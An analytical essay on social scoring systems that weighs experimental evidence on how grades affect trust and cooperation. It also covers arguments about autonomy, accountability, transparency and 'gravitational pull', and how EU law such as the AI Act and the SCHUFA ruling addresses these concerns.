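Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would stop the gap growing after 22 rounds, but it would leave one person at the top and the other at the bottom. Pulling scores towards the average works better. If the system also took back 25% of each person's distance from the average every round, the gap would shrink by 5% a round, from 2 to about 1.2 in ten rounds. Letting old records expire can have this effect, and so can recalculating the score from recent conduct. Uber does roughly this by averaging only the last 500 ratings.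 Breaking the link between the score and the opportunities that affect it also helps, for example by keeping credit reports away from employers.

Nobody knows whether a real social score would amplify differences by 20% a round, by 2% or not at all. Cristianini and Scantamburlo argue from analogies, including stock market flash crashes and the concentration of wealth, and don't offer a model. The analogies are a good reason to test for positive feedback before launching a system, but they can't show how strong that feedback would be.

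### Whether scores make people behave better

Even a stable score would be hard to justify if it didn't improve conduct. *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust* (Genevsky, 2025) reports three experiments whose design and analysis were registered in advance, with 2,446 participants in total after exclusions. Participants first answered questions about their finances, moral behaviour and social status. In the first two experiments, they then received a grade of A, B or C that was supposedly based on their answers but was actually random.

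In the first experiment, 1,116 online workers played a public goods game in groups of four. Each decided how much of a 50-cent bonus to put into a common pot, which the experimenter tripled and divided equally. A player who puts in 10 cents gets back 7.5, losing 2.5, while the other three gain 7.5 each. When players could see one another's grades, contributions fell by an estimated 1.83 (apparently in cents, so under 4% of the bonus). People with an A or B gave less than people who played without grades, and everyone gave less to groups with lower grades.

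In the second experiment, 773 students played a trust game. A sender passes on some of ten credits, the amount triples, and the receiver decides how much to return. Senders passed on 0.17 credits less on average when they saw grades. This effect is small and could partly reflect the order of play, since the round without grades always came first. The results for receivers are more troubling, because they returned less to low-graded senders even when those senders had passed on the same amount as others.

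In the third, 557 students looked at the results of earlier games and rated the players. They rated low-graded players worse on every trait, including warmth and competence, and gave them less credit for generosity. Genevsky describes these perceptions as resistant to change. That seems a bit strong, because low-graded players who contributed more did become more attractive as partners, and each step down in grade reduced that benefit by less than a tenth.

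The average drop in cooperation also depends on who meets whom. Participants in the first experiment faced A, B and C partners equally often. The estimates imply that they gave more to a group of three A partners than people gave when they saw no grades, so grades might have raised average cooperation in a population where nearly everyone had an A. The finding that grades shift cooperation away from people with low grades is more robust. Because the grades were random and never changed, nobody could earn a better one by behaving well, so the experiments test only the part of a feedback loop in which labels affect people.

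In *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags had 148 participants, mostly students, play repeated trust games in communities of four. In two versions, a system graded receivers from A to E on how fairly they returned money, and senders could look up the grade before deciding. In the third, participants only got reminders to be fair. Receivers returned 52% of the money with reminders alone, 59% with grades, and 67% when they could also see the numerical scores and ranges behind the grades. Senders trusted others more only when these details were visible, sending 7.9 units out of ten instead of 6.4. But they also sent about 6.7 units less to a partner with a C than to one with an A, compared with 3.5 less when they couldn't see how the grades worked.

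Scores can improve conduct when conduct determines the score, at least in a small group with one well-defined kind of fairness, but some of that improvement leaves the people with the lowest scores worse off.

Kuwabara (2015), in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, tested whether the improvement lasts without the score. In the experiment, 101 students hired simulated agents in an online market. Some had a contract that would very probably fine a bad agent, some saw the agents' reputation scores, some kept the same agent throughout, and some had no protection. After eight rounds, everyone moved to a market with no protection. Students with contracts trusted the most before the move and the least after it. After the move, students from the reputation market hired agents for about 1.6 more hours, out of a possible ten, than those who had never had protection.

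In a companion experiment, 83 students took the agent's role. They were again more trustworthy after reputation scores than after contracts, though one reasonable comparison showed no significant advantage over having had no enforcement. Kuwabara argues that a contract makes good conduct look forced, while a reputation leaves enough risk for people to see themselves as trusting or honest.

This is encouraging for eBay but less so for a state. Kuwabara's reputation scores carried no direct fine, and other traders decided how to interpret them. A government that automatically attaches penalties to a score is closer to the contract, which produced the best behaviour while it was in force and the worst afterwards. A survey by Loefflad and Grossklags (2024), reported in *How the Types of Consequences in Social Scoring Systems Shape People's Perceptions*, suggests a similar problem. People with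 bad scores said they would change their behaviour, but not because they thought the system was legitimate.

Kuwabara's result also depends on partners who behave well, since the simulated agents always delivered good service. When Iris Bohnet and Steffen Huck ran a similar experiment with real partners, cooperation under the reputation system rarely exceeded 50%, and trust fell back to the ordinary level once the system ended.

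None of these games can show what a score would do to a whole society. They lasted between a single session and about ten days, mostly with students and small stakes, and nobody lost a flat or a job because of a low grade. They also couldn't show a proxy becoming less accurate over time, because the experimenters saw exactly how much each player gave or returned, while a government has only tax records, complaints and other data that reaches its databases. Comparing cities that adopt a score at different times would give better evidence, provided that somebody measured conduct by something other than the score.

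## Autonomy, accountability and the difficulty of opting out

Cristianini and Scantamburlo would still object if such a comparison showed that scores improve conduct, because the worries they class as ethical and political apply even to a system that works as its builders intended. People might behave better but lose some of their ability to decide for themselves how to behave, with nobody answerable for the change and no realistic way to refuse it.

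### The argument from autonomy

Cristianini and Scantamburlo mostly raise autonomy through questions, but the questions rest on three premises:

1. Incentives can change what people do while bypassing their deliberation about it.
2. People who live with scores come to judge themselves and others by them.
3. Moral habits need judgement as well as repetition.

If all three are true, a scoring system could train a whole society to behave well while leaving its members worse at working out what good behaviour is.

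The premise about deliberation fits poorly with the rest of the paper, which assumes that citizens respond rationally to their scores. A woman who reads the points table and decides that 20 points are worth a day's volunteering has deliberated, though she may not have asked whether the volunteering does any good.

The premise is more convincing when applied to groups. Cristianini and Scantamburlo give the example of a school that adopts a digital platform to regulate its activity. They think families and teachers should debate the decision first, because it assumes that every family has a suitable device and accepts the educational values behind the platform's functions. If the school just introduces the platform with its rules built in, nobody has that debate, however carefully each parent then responds to the rules.

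Cristianini and Scantamburlo support the premise about self-judgement with reports that some Chinese dating sites encourage users to display their Sesame Credit scores. They think this invites people to treat creditworthiness as a sign of attractiveness, and they ask whether scores could produce a new class system. The experiments with graded players support half of the premise, since participants did judge others by their grades. It is less clear that people come to judge themselves this way, since the main study the paper relies on here is about how law schools responded to rankings.

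The premise about habits draws on Aristotle and the American philosopher John Dewey. Repetition can make someone punctual or generous, but the person also has to judge which habits are worth having. Zou (2021), in *Disenchanting Trust*, applies a similar idea to China's social credit system. Zou borrows a distinction between confidence, which relies on a system that will punish bad conduct, and trust, which means taking a risk on someone whose conduct is uncertain. A score supplies confidence, so people have fewer occasions to practise trust. Zou also objects to rewarding conduct that shouldn't need a reward, as the city of Rongcheng did when it gave people points for looking after elderly parents.

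Aristotle may not support this argument, because he also wrote that lawgivers make citizens good by training their habits. Parents reward children for telling the truth, and most children still tell it, more or less, after the rewards stop. The argument depends on whether scored adults would also keep behaving well once the scoring stopped. Kuwabara's market experiment is some evidence that they might after reputation scores, though not after contracts with fines, so the premise is more plausible for a score with automatic penalties.

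### What a score adds to fines, taxes and prices

The argument can be tested against the ways governments already steer people, such as the speeding fines and cigarette taxes that Cristianini and Scantamburlo mention. If a cigarette tax respects a smoker's autonomy, it isn't obvious why a loss of points would violate it.

One difference is that a smoking tax, like a speeding ticket, is settled once it is paid. The smoker can carry on smoking and think the government is wrong about it. If smoking lowered her score instead, she would have to consider that score in everything else she did.

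Personalisation can also make rules harder to oppose. Suppose a system learns that Anna responds to a £5 discount, while Ben responds only to the threat of losing his travel pass, and it uses whichever works on each of them. Smokers who all pay the same tax can campaign together against it, but Anna and Ben may not know that they face different rules. If the system also keeps adjusting the rules as it learns, there may be no stable rule for anyone to oppose.

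These are all differences of degree. A criminal record can also affect people in many parts of their lives, and a manager may watch an employee all day. Some personalised incentives are fairer than uniform ones, such as fines that rise with income. So the argument doesn't show that every score is worse than every tax. A driving score that affects only the price of car insurance is close to an ordinary price, unlike a secret, constantly changing score that affects jobs, housing and travel.

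### Who answers for the machine

Cristianini and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there is "no homunculus in charge" of autonomous social machines, meaning no little person inside who directs everything. But Cristianini and Scantamburlo wrote in 2019 that whoever sets the rules for calculating scores can steer everyone in the database. These claims seem to conflict, because anyone who can steer the group is at least partly in charge.

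The conflict mostly disappears if we separate choosing the rules from foreseeing their effects. Suppose a city council awards 20 points for each day of volunteering. The council chose that rule, and no volunteer can change it. But the council may not have foreseen that some people would sign in at a charity and go home, or that people who care for sick relatives would fall behind because they have no free days. Such mistakes are likely because it is hard to design incentives for a whole group, so the council has a lot of power but can't control its effects well.

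It still seems reasonable to hold the council responsible for the rule from the start, for any effects it could have foreseen, and for keeping the rule once other effects become visible. The council can't avoid that last responsibility by not checking for those effects, so it needs something like O'Reilly's periodic review. Beer's dictum doesn't help much here, because anyone assigning blame needs to know what the council could have expected.

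The EU's AI Act already draws a similar line for manipulative software, banning some systems that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a provider can break this rule without intending to. For example, a provider breaks it if its well-being chatbot leads some users to exercise without rest or water until they suffer a heart attack, and the provider could have expected this but took no suitable precautions. Harm from outside factors that the provider could not reasonably foresee or control doesn't count.

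Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations each choose one rule. A credit agency calculates a score, a bank sets the minimum score for a loan, and a landlord uses the same minimum for tenants. Somebody may end up with neither a loan nor a flat, although none of the three chose that result. Cristianini and Scantamburlo call for "cooperative responsibility", shared among platform owners, participants and others. This is sensible, but unless somebody assigns the shares, each organisation can blame the others.

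### The transparency dilemma

People can't hold anyone to account for a rule they have never seen, which is a good reason to publish it. Cristianini and Scantamburlo see a dilemma, because people can game a public formula but can't work out how to improve their scores if it is secret. Similar choices arise over whether people should see their own scores and whether others should.

Gaming is mostly a problem when a score relies on proxies. If the council counts signatures on a sign-in sheet, people who know the formula can raise their scores by signing without attending. If a score depends only on whether people pay their taxes on time, they can raise it only by paying on time, and the government has no reason to object. Governments can partly address gaming by publishing the standard and keeping the checks secret, as tax authorities do when they publish the rules for what people owe but not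 which returns they will audit. This works less well for a score that a program has learned from thousands of signals, because there may be no separate standard to publish.

The trust-game experiment by Loefflad and colleagues tested the other half of the dilemma, whether people do better when they understand their scores. The researchers ran it at the Technical University of Munich in 2022, with about 50 participants in each of its three versions: reminders, grades alone, and grades with the scores behind them. In each round, both members of a pair started with 10 units. Whatever the sender passed on doubled, so a sender who gave all 10 left the receiver with 30. The system counted a return as fair if it left both players with the same amount, which in this case meant returning 15.

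Everyone in the two graded versions started with 1,000 points and an A. A receiver who kept all 20 units that arrived lost 38 points. The deduction was four points for each unit kept up to a third of the 20, two for each unit between a third and a half, and one for each of the next five.

Besides raising trust and fair returns, the more transparent version narrowed the gaps in earnings. The average difference between a community's highest and lowest earners was 1.26 units, compared with 1.84 under grades alone and 3.97 under reminders. Average earnings per round were also highest, at 14.95 units, compared with 13.42 and 13.14. The 14.95 may be a misprint, since the average amount sent implies about 14, but the ranking would be the same with either figure.

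Participants also rated the transparent system as more legitimate, more effective and fairer in its procedures. In the version with grades alone, people who had been treated worse because of a low grade thought less of the system. Loefflad and colleagues found no such link in the transparent version, even though senders there punished low grades more heavily. Perhaps these participants accepted their treatment because they understood it. They may also have come to see themselves as the grade described them, as the autonomy argument predicts. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

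The experiment provides little evidence about gaming. Even in the transparent version, participants got only hints about how the system deducted points, not a published formula, and they could protect their scores only by returning more money. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with a formula that participants could read and a proxy that they could fake.

### Gravitational pull

Someone who dislikes a scoring system could, in principle, refuse to join. Cristianini and Scantamburlo use "gravitational pull" for the way a system becomes harder to refuse as it grows. Their example is ORCID, which gives researchers identification numbers to distinguish people with the same name. Many journals require the number, which also helps link researchers to citation indices. They imagine a point at which every researcher would have to accept whatever scoring system came with the number. They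 don't claim that this has happened, and they see nothing particularly sinister in academic scoring.

Cristianini and Scantamburlo think that drift towards a social score would most likely start from a score for a particular profession or from a national ID system, which can connect many sources of personal information. Estonia has such an ID system. Its citizens must have an ID card, and a platform called X-Road lets separate public and private databases exchange information about them. As far as Cristianini and Scantamburlo could tell, citizens could deny access to their data only in health care, although an audit trail recorded who had looked at it.

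Estonia illustrates the infrastructure well but not its gravitational pull, because parliament made the card compulsory. Germany's main credit agency, SCHUFA, is a better example of the pull. The paper quotes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who said that SCHUFA assessed three-quarters of Germans and that people needed its rating to rent a home or get a loan. The pressure comes from landlords and lenders, who find the rating useful because it covers so many people.

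In a simple model of how this can go wrong, joining a scoring system makes each person worse off by 3 units, through lost privacy and effort. Staying out makes a person worse off by 10 units times the share of people who have joined, because employers and landlords become more suspicious of anyone without a score.

| Share who have joined | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out | Cheaper choice |
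|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 0 | Stay out |
| 20% | 3 | 2 | Stay out |
| 30% | 3 | 3 | Equal |
| 40% | 3 | 4 | Join |
| 100% | 3 | 10 | Join |

Nobody wants to be the first to join or the only one to leave, so membership is stable both when nobody belongs and when everybody does. The tipping point is 30% membership, below which people leave and above which they join until everyone belongs. Everyone then loses 3, whereas they would have lost nothing if the system had never caught on.

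A company or government that wanted universal membership would therefore only have to get slightly more than 30% of people to join, perhaps by offering free gifts or making the score compulsory for a few professions. Everyone else would then join without further push. Each of them would have made a reasonable choice, but that wouldn't mean they wanted to live in a scored society. Getting out would be harder, because leaving benefits a person only if more than 70% of people leave at about the same time.

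The model leaves out any benefit from membership. Telephones also became harder to do without as more people had them, but few regret this, because a telephone is more useful when everyone has one. If a universal score gave each person a benefit worth more than 3, the pull would leave them better off. Gravitational pull is therefore not bad in itself, but it makes high membership poor evidence that a system is good.

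### What European law covers

European law now addresses several of these worries. The AI Act's ban on some kinds of social scoring took effect on 2 February 2025, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) notes. It covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Such a system is illegal if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to what the person did, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban applies to both public bodies and private companies.

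The citizen score that Cristianini and Scantamburlo imagine would almost certainly be illegal in the EU. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices give the example of a government that rates people on their social interactions, purchases and punctuality with bills, and makes it harder for low scorers to travel, rent a flat or find a job. They also rule out a municipal score used to withdraw benefits from residents partly because they returned library books late or volunteered too little. The guidelines are not binding, and they leave authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

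The ban therefore fairly directly addresses the worry about a single score being used against people in every context. It does much less about scores used in only one context. Lenders can still score customers on relevant financial data, and insurers can charge more for dangerous driving if the increase is proportionate. The ban covers passengers' ratings of drivers only if an AI system combines them with other information and the remaining conditions apply. Loefflad and colleagues deliberately used their score only in the context that produced it, and low scorers still fared badly. A points table like Suining county's might also fall outside this ban, because officials can add up fixed penalties without an AI system.

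Under the Commission's guidelines, both the provider of a scoring system and the organisation using it must be able to justify the practice if the authorities check, and explain how the system works and where its data come from. The 2023 SCHUFA ruling does more to close the accountability gap between the agency that calculates a score and the bank that uses it. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes how a man whose credit application had failed because of his SCHUFA score asked for information about the logic behind the score and for the erasure of his data.

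EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) whether producing a credit score is itself such a decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that it is if a third party such as a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, keep or end a contract. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the duty to respect that right now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender, even though the agency only supplies the score. The ruling doesn't forbid credit scores, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether a national exemption applied.

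The Platform Work Directive covers the workers whose ratings inspired O'Reilly. Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) says EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive requires more transparency, human oversight and accountability when software manages people who work through platforms, and makes it easier for them to establish that they are employees. Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk* says it aims to protect more than 28 million people. The directive partly makes up for the AI Act's light treatment of driver ratings, but it depends on national laws, and in April Ius Laboris was still tracking which countries had passed them.

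These laws barely address some of the paper's worries. No regulator checks whether a lawful score makes people worse at moral judgement, and it is hard to see how one could. The laws also don't give scored people a vote on how a lawful score should weigh their conduct, which was the stronger version of the worry about deliberation. Transparency rules may help people plan, but they can also lead others to treat low scorers more harshly.

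The largest gap in these rules is that they do not address gravitational pull. A credit score can comply with all of them and still become necessary for renting a home. A law aimed at this problem would have to make refusal easier, for instance by forbidding landlords to hold the lack of a score against an applicant. In the model above, if the burden of staying out were 2 times the share who had joined instead of 10 times, it would never exceed 2. The burden of joining would still be 3, so even a universal system would lose its members.
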